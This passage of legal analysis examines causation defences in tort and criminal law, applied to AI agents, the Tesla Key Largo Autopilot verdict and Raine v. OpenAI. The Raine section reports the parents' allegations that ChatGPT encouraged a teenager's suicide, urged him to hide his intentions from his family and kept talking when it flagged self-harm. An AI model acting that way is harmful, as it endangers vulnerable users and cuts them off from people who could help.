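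The same reasoning would apply if an AI dispatch agent sent an ambulance to the wrong address and the patient died. Suppose the patient would have lived if the ambulance had arrived on time, but with severe brain damage. A careless developer would then owe the value of that life, not of a healthy one.

How far this defence extends is disputed. Dillof (2014), in *Doomed Steamers and Merged Fires*, begins with a taxi passenger who dies in a crash when untreatable brain cancer would have ended his career in six months anyway. It is well established that the driver owes only six months' wages. Dillof then imagines a crash that permanently disables a healthy passenger on the way to a cruise ship. The ship sails without him, hits an iceberg and sinks, drowning everyone on board. Commentators disagree about whether the sinking should reduce the damages the driver owes. Dillof takes the minority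 view that it should, on the principle that damages should fall when the victim would otherwise have suffered the very same harm.

Timing is one way to distinguish the two passengers, since the cancer was already present at the time of the crash and the iceberg came later. The parties in *Jobling* accepted a distinction of this sort, agreeing that the disease would certainly have counted if it had been dormant when he slipped. Lord Wilberforce found the distinction unattractive because it would force doctors to say, and judges to decide, whether a symptomless disease had begun before or after a particular date. Similarly, an engineer might struggle to say whether a fault that would have brought down a company's servers the following month was already in the software when an AI agent deleted the company's files.

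### A precaution that would have been useless

A defendant can also admit carelessness but argue that care would not have prevented the harm. In its simple form, this defence defeats the claim, because courts ask whether the careless aspect of the conduct made a difference. Fischer gives the example of a barge captain who could not swim, fell overboard and sank before anyone could have thrown him a life buoy. The barge's owner had failed to provide any buoys but was not liable. An AI developer who skipped a safety test would likewise win by proving that the test could not have detected the fault.

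The defence is harder to assess when the precaution would have been useless only because somebody else was careless too. The usual illustration is *Saunders*, an Alabama case about a rental car, but it fits poorly because nobody established that the brakes were bad. The Supreme Court of Alabama readily held that a car rental company must inspect the brakes to protect people in the street as well as its customers. But the court also approved two jury instructions the company had requested, without quoting them, so it is impossible to tell whether the judges meant to excuse a company whose brakes had failed, or only one whose brakes worked but whose customer had not used them.

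On the usual account, the court excused a company whose brakes were bad. Wright now says the court held only that there was too little evidence of a defect. This is closer to the ruling, though the judges did not find that the brakes were sound.

Wright has given opposite answers to the hypothetical version, in which the brakes were certainly bad. In the 2001 article, Wright gave priority to the driver's omission, reasoning that the brakes matter only once someone presses the pedal. The bad brakes therefore never came into play, and the driver alone caused the injury. By 2025 Wright gave priority to the company's omission on the same facts and concluded that the company, not the driver, was the cause.

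Fischer showed that the NESS test doesn't settle the matter by itself, with the case of a driver who does not brake a car whose brakes do not work. A moving car, a pedestrian in its path and the driver's failure to brake are enough for a collision, and the driver's failure is necessary to that set. The car, the pedestrian and the defective brakes are also enough, which makes the company's failure necessary to a sufficient set too. Hart and Honoré accept both results in a similar case, where two people each fail to turn off a switch and a fire starts that only turning off both switches could have prevented. Yet they deny that an employer causes an injury by failing to provide safety equipment that the worker would not have used. Fischer finds these positions hard to reconcile. Wright replied in 2001 that neither switch depends on the other, whereas safety equipment does nothing until someone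 tries to use it.

Fischer concludes that judges have to decide such cases on policy, and Wright's change of mind lends some support to this. The simplest course is to call both failures causes and then decide openly who should pay. Wright's distinction between innocent and wrongful causes helps with the second step. The pedestrian would have been safe if everyone had been careful, so neither the company nor the driver should escape liability by pointing to the other's failure. There is much less reason to make the barge owner pay, because the barge captain would have drowned even if everyone had been careful.

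### Warnings that nobody reads

Double omissions are harder than merging fires partly because they leave no physical path for an investigator to trace. Fischer's fullest example is a motor home whose wheel nuts must be tightened to a particular degree, which the manufacturer fails to mention in the owner's manual. The buyer never opens the manual, overtightens the nuts and loses a front wheel, and a passenger is hurt in the crash. The manufacturer and the buyer can each argue that the crash would have happened anyway because of the other's omission.

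Courts have often missed the problem. In a 1987 Louisiana case, a manufacturer wrote a note to clarify its confusing instructions for installing a fireplace, but failed to give it to the buyer. A carpenter who had read little of the instructions installed the fireplace wrongly, and the house caught fire. The court excused the manufacturer because the carpenter would not have read the note, and held the carpenter liable for not reading the instructions. The same but-for test should have excused the carpenter too, since the instructions he ignored were inadequate, but the court did not apply it to him.

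Some courts presume that the user would have read and followed an adequate warning, a rule often called the heeding presumption. It helps because courts would otherwise usually have to guess. The user may be dead, and a surviving user who swears to having read every label has an obvious reason to say so. How much the presumption helps depends on what the manufacturer may prove in reply. When Fischer surveyed the cases in 1992, some courts let the manufacturer rebut it by showing that this user did not read labels, which again left courts guessing what the user would have done. Oklahoma instead considered what a reasonable person would have done, so a victim could recover even if the actual user would certainly have ignored the warning. A few courts went further and required only that the sale of the product, without its warning, had caused the injury.

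The Oklahoma approach seems the best of these for injured third parties. It excuses a manufacturer whose warning would not have helped even a careful reader, but not one whose only excuse is that the reader was careless. It is more generous to a victim who ignored the label, though a court can reduce the damages for their carelessness.

### An alert that the reviewer would have ignored

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to check prescriptions, and a pharmacist is supposed to investigate every alert. The developer carelessly failed to test the agent on one drug, and the agent raises no alert when a doctor orders ten times the right dose of that drug. The patient suffers kidney failure. The developer then obtains the hospital's records, which show that the pharmacist dismissed 95% of alerts without opening them.

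If the court applies the but-for test, the developer wins, because an alert would probably have changed nothing. The hospital can argue that even an attentive pharmacist would have had no alert to investigate. A heeding presumption, which assumes that the pharmacist would have heeded an alert, wouldn't help the patient much if the developer can rebut it with evidence about this pharmacist. Such evidence was scarce when the precaution was a printed label, but software can record every click, which makes the presumption easier to rebut.

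The standard of proof makes this worse. If the agent missed 1,000 dangerous prescriptions and the pharmacist would have acted on 5% of the alerts, alerts would have protected about 50 patients. No patient could show that they were more likely than not one of the 50, so the developer would pay none of them. Under Oklahoma's approach, the developer would be liable to the patients whom a reasonable pharmacist would have protected.

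The result also depends on why the pharmacist ignored the alerts. If the agent raised so many false alarms that nobody could have investigated them all, the patient should complain about the alert system as a whole. Fischer similarly argues that the but-for test works normally when users miss a warning because the print is too small, since a properly designed warning would have caught their attention.

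The patient might also argue that the agent should have blocked the prescription without waiting for the pharmacist. Blocking it would have prevented the injury however inattentive the pharmacist was, so the failure to block it is a but-for cause. Wright makes this argument about a Florida crash in which a driver could override a Tesla's automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. The argument works only if a careful developer would have built the agent to block the prescription, and hospitals may have good reasons for not letting software overrule a doctor.

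### Civil-law systems

German lawyers have separate names for these arguments. They call the claim about a useless precaution "lawful alternative conduct", meaning that the defendant broke a rule but the same harm would have followed if the defendant had obeyed it. German courts generally allow this defence unless it would defeat the purpose of the rule. The defendant has to prove it, as under the heeding presumption. For example, a doctor who did not explain the risks of an operation may try to prove that the patient would have agreed to it anyway.

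"Reserve causes" are the German counterpart of later causes and doomed victims. German courts generally ignore them when valuing property the defendant destroyed, unless the property was already on the way to ruin. The courts do take them into account for continuing losses such as earnings. The reservoir firms would therefore have to pay for the mill building despite the later earthquake, but not for the profits that the earthquake would have stopped. A reserve cause does not help the defendant if a third party would have been liable for it, which matches the result in *Baker*.

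The Principles of European Tort Law, a model code that a group of scholars published in 2005, cover these situations in separate articles. Article 3:101 contains the but-for test, and article 3:102 treats each of several activities as a cause if each alone would have caused the damage at the same time. Under article 3:104, a later activity that would have caused the same damage generally doesn't count once the damage is complete. If the damage is continuing, both activities count as causes from the time of the later one, so Baker could have claimed against the robbers for the whole disability as well. Article 3:106 makes victims bear losses to the extent that these probably came from their own sphere, which fits the result in *Jobling*. Articles 3:103 and 3:105 cover uncertainty about which activity caused the damage or how much of it each caused. The code has no separate article on lawful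 alternative conduct.

### The four claims compared

The table gives the usual position in English and American law.

| The defendant's claim | Effect on liability | Effect on damages |
|---|---|---|
| Another cause was operating at the same time and was enough | Usually none, though some authority excuses a defendant if the other cause was innocent | Usually none |
| A later cause would have produced the same loss | None, because the defendant still caused the original injury | Continuing losses stop if the later cause was innocent, but not if it was someone else's tort |
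| The victim was already about to suffer the loss | Usually none, unless the victim had nothing left to lose | The defendant pays only for what the victim would otherwise have kept |
| The missing precaution would have changed nothing | Defeats the claim, except that courts disagree about double omissions | None if the claim succeeds |

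## Is the criminal law stricter about causation?

American criminal courts often insist on the but-for test where a tort court might relax it, at least when the crime requires a particular result such as a death. But they also convict people who intentionally helped with a crime, even if their help made no difference to the result. Whether criminal law is stricter therefore depends on what the defendant intended and which offence the prosecutor chooses.

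### *Burrage v. United States*

The leading case for a strict approach is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014). One morning in April 2010, Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, smoked marijuana, injected oxycodone, and then bought a gram of heroin from Marcus Burrage. He injected heroin that day and again after midnight, and his wife found him dead in the morning. His body also contained two sedatives, alprazolam and clonazepam.

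Selling that much heroin ordinarily carries a sentence of up to 20 years, or 20 years to life if a death "results from" use of the drug. At trial, a toxicologist called heroin a contributing factor, and a medical examiner gave the cause of death as mixed drug intoxication. Neither could say whether Banka would have lived without the heroin, though the medical examiner thought death would have been "very less likely".

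Burrage's lawyers wanted the jury to decide whether Banka would have died without the heroin. The judge instead told the jurors that the heroin only had to be "a contributing cause" of his death. They convicted Burrage, and he received a 20-year sentence.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that part of the conviction. Justice Scalia reasoned that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation. In his example, if a baseball team's first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1–0, the victory resulted from the home run. But nobody would say that if the team won 5–2, because it would have won without the home run.

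The government argued that overdoses needed a looser rule, because at least 46% of overdose deaths in 2010 involved more than one drug. It wanted the heroin to count as a cause if it contributed to a combined intoxication that was a but-for cause of death. A leading tort treatise had suggested much the same rule for groups of defendants, making each one a cause if their combined conduct passes the but-for test and testing them one at a time would excuse them all. That rule would make each of the five reservoir firms a cause. Scalia pointed out that, as of 1984, no judicial opinion had approved it.

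The court held that the longer sentence requires but-for causation, at least where the drug was not enough by itself to kill. Scalia acknowledged that when a stabbing and a shooting are each fatal and happen at the same moment, courts generally hold both attackers liable for homicide. He neither accepted nor rejected that rule for duplicative causes, because no expert was prepared to say that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. Without such an exception, the statute would punish two dealers who each sell half of a fatal dose more harshly than two who each sell a full one. Both half doses are but-for causes, so each dealer faces at least 20 years, but that minimum would not apply to the sellers of the full doses because neither dose is a but-for cause.

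Some of the strictness comes from the standard of proof. In a civil suit, Banka's family would only have to show that he would probably have lived without the heroin, and the medical examiner's evidence might persuade a jury of that. A prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he would have lived.

### Why long sentences favour a strict test

Scalia also relied on lenity, the principle that courts should resolve real doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Justice Ginsburg disagreed with some of his reasoning about other statutes but agreed with the result on this ground. A vague test also gives people little idea of what will send them to prison. Scalia asked whether a drug that made death 50% more likely would be enough, or 15%, or 5%, and the government could not say how large a contribution had to be.

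The usual complaint about the but-for test, that it lets wrongdoers off, is weaker here than in tort, because Burrage was still guilty of selling heroin and could still receive a long prison sentence. The decision also did not make the longer sentence especially hard to impose. Weinstein (2019), in *When Cause-in-Fact Is, in Fact, Not the Solution*, accepts that the but-for test is narrower than the tests it replaced, but argues that it did not narrow the provision's reach. The court did not decide whether a dealer must have been able to foresee the death.

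In *Fleming v. United States* (2020), the D.C. Court of Appeals applied the same reasoning to murder. Michael Jones died in a gunfight, and because the bullet had broken up, nobody could tell whether it came from Bernard Fleming, from Fleming's ally or from a man on Jones's own side. The trial judge had told the jury that Fleming caused the death if, among other things, his conduct was a "substantial factor" in it. The appeals court reversed the conviction because the jury might have convicted Fleming for firing a single shot after the fight had started, when Jones would very likely have died anyway.

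In *Parker v. United States* (2025), the D.C. Court of Appeals threw out Timothy Parker's manslaughter conviction from a 2010 shoot-out between two gangs. The prosecutor had told the jury that it didn't matter who had shot the bystander. On appeal, the government argued that Parker was a but-for cause anyway, because he had planned the fight, fired first, or armed himself and lain in wait. The court found a reasonable probability that a properly instructed jury would have rejected all three claims.

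### The Model Penal Code and the states

*Burrage* interprets a federal statute, and states may define causation differently. Many of them started from the Model Penal Code, a template published by the American Law Institute. Section 2.03(1)(a) of the Code defines causation by the but-for test. Hawaii is among the states that use this test, and the official commentary treats any questions that remain once the test is met as questions about the defendant's culpability.

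The Institute rejected a proposal to add a substantial-factor test to the Code. Johnson (2016), in *Cause-in-Fact After Burrage v. United States*, describes how Herbert Wechsler, the Code's chief drafter, proposed to handle two simultaneous fatal shots without that test. The jury would describe the result as death "from two bullet wounds", so each shot would be necessary for it. Similarly, every vote at the reservoir is necessary for "a flood from five votes to open". Critics call this circular because whoever writes the description has already decided which causes to include. Johnson adds that Burrage would also have been convicted under this approach, since Banka would not have died of that particular mixture of drugs without the heroin.

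Johnson also disputes Scalia's claim that state courts usually require but-for causation. Scalia cited three state decisions for this claim, but one was about the motive for a hate crime and another was about excluding evidence from a trial. Johnson finds that courts widely use two looser rules in homicide cases.

One is that anybody who hastens a death, "even by a moment", causes it. Johnson's main example is Ronald Phillips, who fatally beat a child named Sheila two days after her mother had injured her so badly that she might have died anyway. An appeal court upheld his conviction because he had hastened her death. Prosecutors still need evidence that the death came sooner. In another case, a father and a second person had separately beaten his six-year-old son, and a doctor could not tell the effects of the two injuries apart. Testimony that the father's blows would have shortened the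 boy's life came too late in the trial, and the father's manslaughter conviction did not stand.

The reservoir example shows how arbitrary this rule can be. Suppose a resident drowned in the flood and the agents voted one second apart instead of simultaneously. The third vote opened the valve. If any of the first three agents had voted to keep it shut, the fourth vote would have opened it a second later. The first three firms therefore hastened the death by a second, and the last two did not hasten it. If the agents had all voted at once, no firm would have hastened the death. Johnson, who defends the rule, concedes that responsibility should not depend on this kind of chance.

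Under the other rule, anybody who contributed to the death caused it, whether or not the contribution was necessary. Courts in Michigan, California and Washington have applied versions of this rule. It covers threshold causes much as the NESS test does, so each of the five votes would probably count as a cause. But jurors don't have to work out which sets of conditions were sufficient.

Some legislatures, by contrast, define causation more narrowly. Arkansas denies causation if the other causes were clearly sufficient and the defendant's conduct clearly insufficient, which describes each reservoir firm. The Maine Legislature's *Result as an element; causation* is stricter: where several causes are in issue, the defendant's conduct must be a but-for cause and must "also have been sufficient by itself" to produce the result. Read literally, that would excuse the firms even after a three-to-two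 vote, when every vote to open was necessary. A draft code for Washington, D.C., quoted in the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Advisory Group Comments on First Draft of Report No. 2*, would make an exception to the but-for test only where each person's conduct was sufficient alone, which covers two fatal bullets but not the firms' votes.

### Help that was not needed

A person who intentionally helps someone commit a crime can be guilty of that crime even if the help was unnecessary. The classic authority is the Alabama Supreme Court's decision in *State ex rel. Attorney General v. Tally, Judge* (1894). Robert Ross had fled Scottsboro, and four armed members of the Skelton family rode after him because of his relationship with a Skelton sister. A relative of Ross telegraphed a warning to Stevenson, where Ross was heading. John Tally, a judge who had married into the Skelton family,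 then telegraphed the operator there, asking him not to let Ross get away. The operator had been about to deliver the warning, but held it back. The Skeltons ambushed Ross and shot him dead.

The court held that it didn't matter that nobody could know whether the warning would have saved Ross. Help is enough if it makes the crime easier or deprives the victim of "a single chance of life", even if he would in all probability have died anyway. This was an impeachment, so Tally was removed from office rather than imprisoned, but the judges applied the criminal standard of proof and found that he had aided a murder. The D.C. Court of Appeals cites the same principle in *Fleming*. Someone who shoots at the victim to help the killer, but misses, can be guilty of murder even if the killer's own shots were enough to kill.

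The help must still have had some effect. Tally had also stood guard at the telegraph office in Scottsboro to stop anyone from warning Ross, but that did not count because the Skeltons didn't know about it, so it could not have encouraged them. One judge dissented partly over this requirement, doubting that, even without Tally's message, the operator would have delivered the warning before the shooting began. The Model Penal Code is more severe because it treats an unsuccessful attempt to help as enough, which Johnson notes departs from the older law.

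Prosecutors who want to argue complicity also have to do so from the start. In *Parker*, the government had told the court that it was charging Parker only with committing the killing himself, so it could not easily argue later that he had helped someone else.

### The leather-spray managers

German judges have decided a case very like the UK Supreme Court's hypothetical example of company directors voting unanimously to sell a dangerous product. Kirsch (2010) gives the chronology in *Wirtschaftsstrafrecht*, a set of lecture notes on business crime. In late autumn 1980, a group of companies began to receive reports that its leather spray was harming customers. The group changed the recipe early the next year and briefly stopped production and sales in April. The managing directors decided against a recall at a special meeting on 12 May 1981, and more customers fell ill after that.

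Each director could argue that voting for a recall would have achieved nothing, because the others would have outvoted him. In its *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest criminal court, rejected this defence on two grounds. Since the directors had decided together, the court treated them as joint perpetrators, each responsible for what they all did. It also held that a director who fails to do his part towards a necessary recall is a cause of the recall not happening, even if his colleagues would have outvoted him. According to the headnotes reproduced by Jusline, a legal database, each director had to do everything possible and reasonable to bring the recall about. A director who argued for it and lost the vote would presumably have done enough.

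This is a double omission on a larger scale, and the court held everyone responsible. The court's second argument applies more widely, because it doesn't depend on the directors having acted together. Only that argument could apply to the reservoir firms, which did not act together, and a court would have to extend it from a duty to recall a product to a duty to check one. The court also accepted that the spray had caused the illnesses, because it could rule out other explanations, even though nobody had identified the harmful ingredient. A prosecutor might use similar reasoning about an AI model when nobody can trace its failure to a particular part.

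### Compensation ordered by a criminal court

A few months after *Burrage*, the US Supreme Court took a much looser approach to causation in *Paroline v. United States*, a case about compensation. Doyle Paroline had pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed a victim whose images thousands of people had viewed. The victim asked for about $3.4 million for lost earnings and treatment under a federal statute that requires offenders to compensate their victims. Her losses would have been practically the same if Paroline had never seen the pictures.

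The majority held that he must pay for some of the losses, but not all of them. It told judges to set an amount that fits the offender's relative role in causing the losses. The amount should be more than a token, but not severe when the offender is one viewer among thousands. Judges could consider how many other offenders had contributed and whether this one had distributed the images or only possessed them. As Johnson notes, the court described such alternative tests of causation as "a kind of legal fiction or construct". It was willing to use one to compensate a victim, though it had refused to loosen the ordinary test to lengthen a prison sentence.

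### Who could face charges over an AI agent?

Prosecutors, like tort claimants, would have to pursue people or companies rather than the agent. The easiest case is a user who deliberately directs an agent to commit a crime. The agent is then a tool, and the causation requirement is met if the crime would not have happened without the user's instruction.

A developer whose system helped that user is harder to convict, mainly because of intent. Under the rule in *Tally*, it would not matter that the user could have managed without the system. But Tally wanted Ross dead, whereas a developer who sells a general-purpose system to millions of people usually knows only that some of them will misuse it. In a case such as Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI, proving what particular people at the company knew and intended may well be harder than proving that the system contributed to the harm.

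Causation matters more when nobody meant any harm. Complicity requires that someone committed a crime, as the D.C. judges note in *Fleming*, and an AI agent that makes a mistake has not committed one. If no human involved committed one either, the prosecutor cannot rely on complicity and has to charge someone directly with an offence such as manslaughter, then prove that this person's own conduct caused the death. The defence that the death would have happened anyway is therefore strongest for defendants who were merely careless.

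Suppose again that the flood drowned a resident, and a prosecutor charges the head of one reservoir firm with negligent homicide. Under the Model Penal Code's test, the defendant can argue that the other four votes would have caused the flood anyway, and should be acquitted. The same argument would probably fail in a state where contributing to a death is enough. Criminal law in many places is therefore stricter about causation than tort law, since a civil court that adopted comment f to section 27 would count all five firms as causes.

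The prosecutor may also have to show that the careless part of the conduct mattered. State courts disagree about whether this is required in drunk-driving cases where a sober driver might have hit the same pedestrian. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *‘Causal overdetermination’ provides middle ground for courts* reports Johnson's proposed compromise of requiring proof only that the driver's intoxication contributed to the mechanism behind the accident. This works for alcohol, which slows a driver's reactions, but it is less clear how failing to run a safety test could contribute to a mechanism.

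### Offences that do not require harm

Prosecutors can avoid many of these problems by charging an attempt. An intruder who hacks into the reservoir's controls and orders the valve to open, intending to drown someone, is guilty of attempted murder even if the five votes opened it a moment earlier, making the intruder's command a preempted cause that killed nobody. An attempt charge would not work against the five firms, because an attempt generally requires intent.

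The offence of endangerment fits careless defendants better, although it usually requires proof that they knew of the risk and ignored it. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits a misdemeanour by recklessly doing something that may put someone else in danger of death or serious injury, so the prosecutor can focus on the risk before the vote rather than what happened afterwards. If the agents err independently, each 10% of the time, a check that stopped one firm's agent from making the mistake would cut the chance of a flood from about 0.86% per vote to 0.37%. Each firm's carelessness therefore more than doubled the risk, even though it made no difference on the night when all five agents were wrong.

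That argument fails if the agents always make the same mistake together. The risk is then 10% whether or not one firm does its check, because the other four agents would still open the valve. A defendant can therefore argue that the danger would have existed without its involvement. A legislature could remove this defence by making it an offence to put an agent in charge of a reservoir without doing the check, even if the check would not have reduced the risk.

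## How have defendants used the argument in lawsuits over AI?

Defendants in lawsuits over AI usually argue that a safer system would have made no difference, because somebody was driving recklessly, was already at risk or had already decided to do harm. A federal jury rejected an argument of this kind from Tesla in 2025. OpenAI has made others in cases over a teenager's suicide and a university shooting, neither of which has reached a jury. Defendants seldom point to a second cause that was enough by itself to produce the harm.

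### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home from work in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone during a call to an airline and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet at about 60 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured her friend Dillon Angulo.

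Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* lists McGee's other mistakes. He was pressing the accelerator and going 17 mph over the limit. He was also using Autopilot on a two-lane road, which the software allowed, although the instructions told drivers to use it only on divided highways without stop signs or cross traffic. The software warned him when he seemed inattentive. If he ignored the warnings, it gave him a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until he put the car in park and back into drive. He received 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on that journey.

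The plaintiffs settled with McGee and went to trial against Tesla. They argued that the car should have had three more features, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal:

- geofencing, which would have stopped Autopilot from working on that road;
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road;
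- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

One of the plaintiffs' experts also thought a longer wait after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this too speculative, but in June 2025 the court left it for the jury to consider.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that wrote its brief with three trade associations, added that no car in 2019 "would have been able to prevent the consequences" of such recklessness. Of the four forms of the defence, this is closest to the claim that a missing precaution would have been useless.

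### Other cars and a better car

The claim about other cars uses the wrong baseline for factual causation. The but-for test compares the crash with what would have happened if the same car, with the same driver on the same road, had had one of the missing features. Whether any other manufacturer sold such a car in 2019 doesn't affect that comparison. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce mentions that the three-point seat belt was invented in 1959. Before then no car had one, but a belt would still have saved some of the drivers who crashed.

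The capabilities of rival cars matter more to whether the Model S was defective than to causation. Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the product was made, and one of its tests is whether the product met an ordinary consumer's expectations. If nobody in 2019 expected a car to brake for an obstacle off the road while the driver was accelerating, Tesla may not have had to provide that feature. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that such braking would have made cars stop for phantom hazards, risking rear-end collisions. These are serious arguments, but if they succeed, the plaintiff loses because the product was not defective. Treating them as arguments about causation would have the strange result that no company ever caused an injury by leaving out an effective safeguard if its whole industry left it out too.

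With the right baseline, the causal question is different for each of the three features. Geofencing would have left McGee to steer himself, and he might have bent down for the phone anyway. A camera that only issued warnings might have done little, since McGee had already ignored so many. Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's attention, but McGee had his foot on the accelerator, so the plaintiffs needed a system that would have braked even so.

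The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also points out that the crash would never have happened if McGee had been watching the road. That makes McGee a but-for cause, but Tesla can be one too. If a better car would have stopped in time, and so would an attentive driver, the crash required both failures. The harm would be overdetermined only if McGee's driving would have caused the crash even with the better design.

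A third possible baseline is a Model S without Autopilot. The plaintiffs did not contend that every car needed the three features, so the U.S. Chamber of Commerce suggests that Tesla might have limited its liability by leaving out driver assistance. This baseline would help Tesla if McGee would have taken his eyes off the road in any car, but it would help the plaintiffs if he did so only because he trusted Autopilot to drive.

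### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The 33% is Tesla's share of responsibility for the crash, not the probability that a better car would have prevented it. Jurors who thought that probability was only 33% should have found that the defects did not cause the crash and awarded nothing against Tesla.

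Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Stempel, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, is pending as No. 26-10858.

Tesla could lose on causation and still pay much less. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory award. Bloom based the cap on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which allowed all $200 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the cap should be based only on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would limit the punitive damages to $127.7 million and the total to about $170 million. It also argues that Tesla should owe no punitive damages because the car met every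 applicable industry standard.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, defective design and negligence. The details below are their account, taken from the *First Amended Complaint* drafted by their lawyers, Edelson PC.

The parents allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it about suicide. They say it encouraged him, gave him practical help and drew him away from his family, including by urging him to hide signs of his intentions from them. They blame two changes to OpenAI's instructions for the system. In May 2024 the company allegedly replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with one telling it never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025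 it allegedly took the subject off its list of disallowed content. The parents say OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted them, although it did cut off requests for copyrighted material.

They allege that these defects were a "substantial factor" in his death, which is California's test of causation.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Claims Journal (2025) quotes it as asserting that a full reading of the chats shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company gave several reasons:

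- Adam had told ChatGPT that he had shown serious risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it.
- ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.
- He had told ChatGPT that people he turned to for help had ignored him.

OpenAI also blamed misuse. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports that the company cited its rules against using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm and bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Misuse is an argument about fault, and it is hard to reconcile with a denial of causation, because if misusing ChatGPT led to the death, ChatGPT played some part in it. But defendants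 may plead inconsistent defences in the alternative, so OpenAI did not concede causation by arguing misuse.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and reported in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

### Was he already at risk, or already certain to die?

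OpenAI's point about earlier risk factors resembles the defence that the victim was already about to suffer the loss. But a vulnerability makes a harm more likely without being a sufficient cause, which would have produced the harm without the defendant. The boy falling from the bridge in New Hampshire may have been certain to die within seconds, but many people live for decades with suicidal thoughts, and Adam had lived with them for several years. That history is some evidence that the thoughts alone were not enough to cause his death, though it is hardly conclusive, since his condition could have got worse for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

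The vulnerability and the chatbot's alleged encouragement may also have produced the harm only in combination. Both would then be causes under the NESS test, because they would belong to the same sufficient set. Tort law has long required careless defendants to take their victims as they find them. For example, someone with brittle bones can recover damages for a fracture that a healthier person would not have suffered.

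The parents must still show that Adam would probably have lived if ChatGPT had been safer. Roughly, this means showing that the alleged defects more than doubled the risk he already faced. They point out that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, after the second change to the instructions, and that messages mentioning self-harm rose tenfold. The timing fits their account, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might also have turned to the chatbot more often.

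OpenAI will presumably ask the judge to include the optional sentence in California's jury instruction that brings in the but-for test. The judge may well agree, because the parents do not describe Adam's earlier troubles as enough by themselves to cause his death.

Adam's earlier risk could also reduce the damages without defeating the claim. As in the bridge case, a jury could consider how long he would probably have lived without ChatGPT, though his youth and the possibility of treatment would make any estimate very uncertain.

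### What a hundred referrals can prove

The referrals to sources of help support OpenAI's defense because they are evidence that the company had built a safeguard. They also suggest that more referrals would have been useless, since Adam did not get the help he needed after the first hundred.

The parents' main complaint, though, is that ChatGPT kept talking to Adam. That complaint compares it with a version that would have refused to discuss the subject, ended the conversation or alerted his parents. How Adam reacted to being referred to a crisis line is weak evidence of how he would have reacted to a refusal. OpenAI's claim that he got round the safeguards is a better argument, because someone who could do that might also have got round a refusal.

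An alert to his parents would have been harder for the teenager to get around. OpenAI might reply by pointing to the part of its answer that, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, partly blames "the failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". If the chatbot failed to send an alert and the family would have ignored one, the case would be a double omission. But there is little evidence that the family would have ignored an alert. The teenager's statements to the chatbot about being ignored do not establish how his parents would have responded to an explicit warning, and many courts would presume that they would have heeded it.

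### Suicide as an intervening act

Even if the Raines proved factual causation, they would still face the limit on scope of liability. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that relieves anyone who was careless earlier of liability. One of the two main exceptions covers a defendant whose wrongdoing left the person unable to resist the impulse or to understand what they were doing. The other covers a defendant who had a duty to guard against suicide itself, such as a hospital or a jail with the person in its care. The suicide can't excuse that defendant, because the duty was to prevent it.

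The Raines make allegations relevant to both exceptions. They allege that ChatGPT fostered a psychological dependency in Adam and validated his suicidal thoughts, which might support the first. For the second, they allege that OpenAI could foresee that vulnerable teenagers would turn to ChatGPT in a crisis, and that its own software was detecting the danger. OpenAI can answer that it sells a general-purpose product and never took charge of Adam the way a hospital takes charge of a patient. Courts have not settled how far the duty extends to a company whose product acts as a confidant.

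An argument about an intervening act differs from a claim that the death would have happened anyway. A defendant can accept that its conduct contributed and still argue that somebody else made the final decision. The two are easy to confuse in front of a jury because evidence of earlier suicidal thoughts supports both.

### How far the courts have got

The *Raine* case has moved slowly. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Raine* among the ChatGPT cases in the coordinated proceeding. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership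 team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Coordination lets one judge deal with questions about ChatGPT's design for all the families at once, but each case will still need separate evidence of what the person would have done without ChatGPT.

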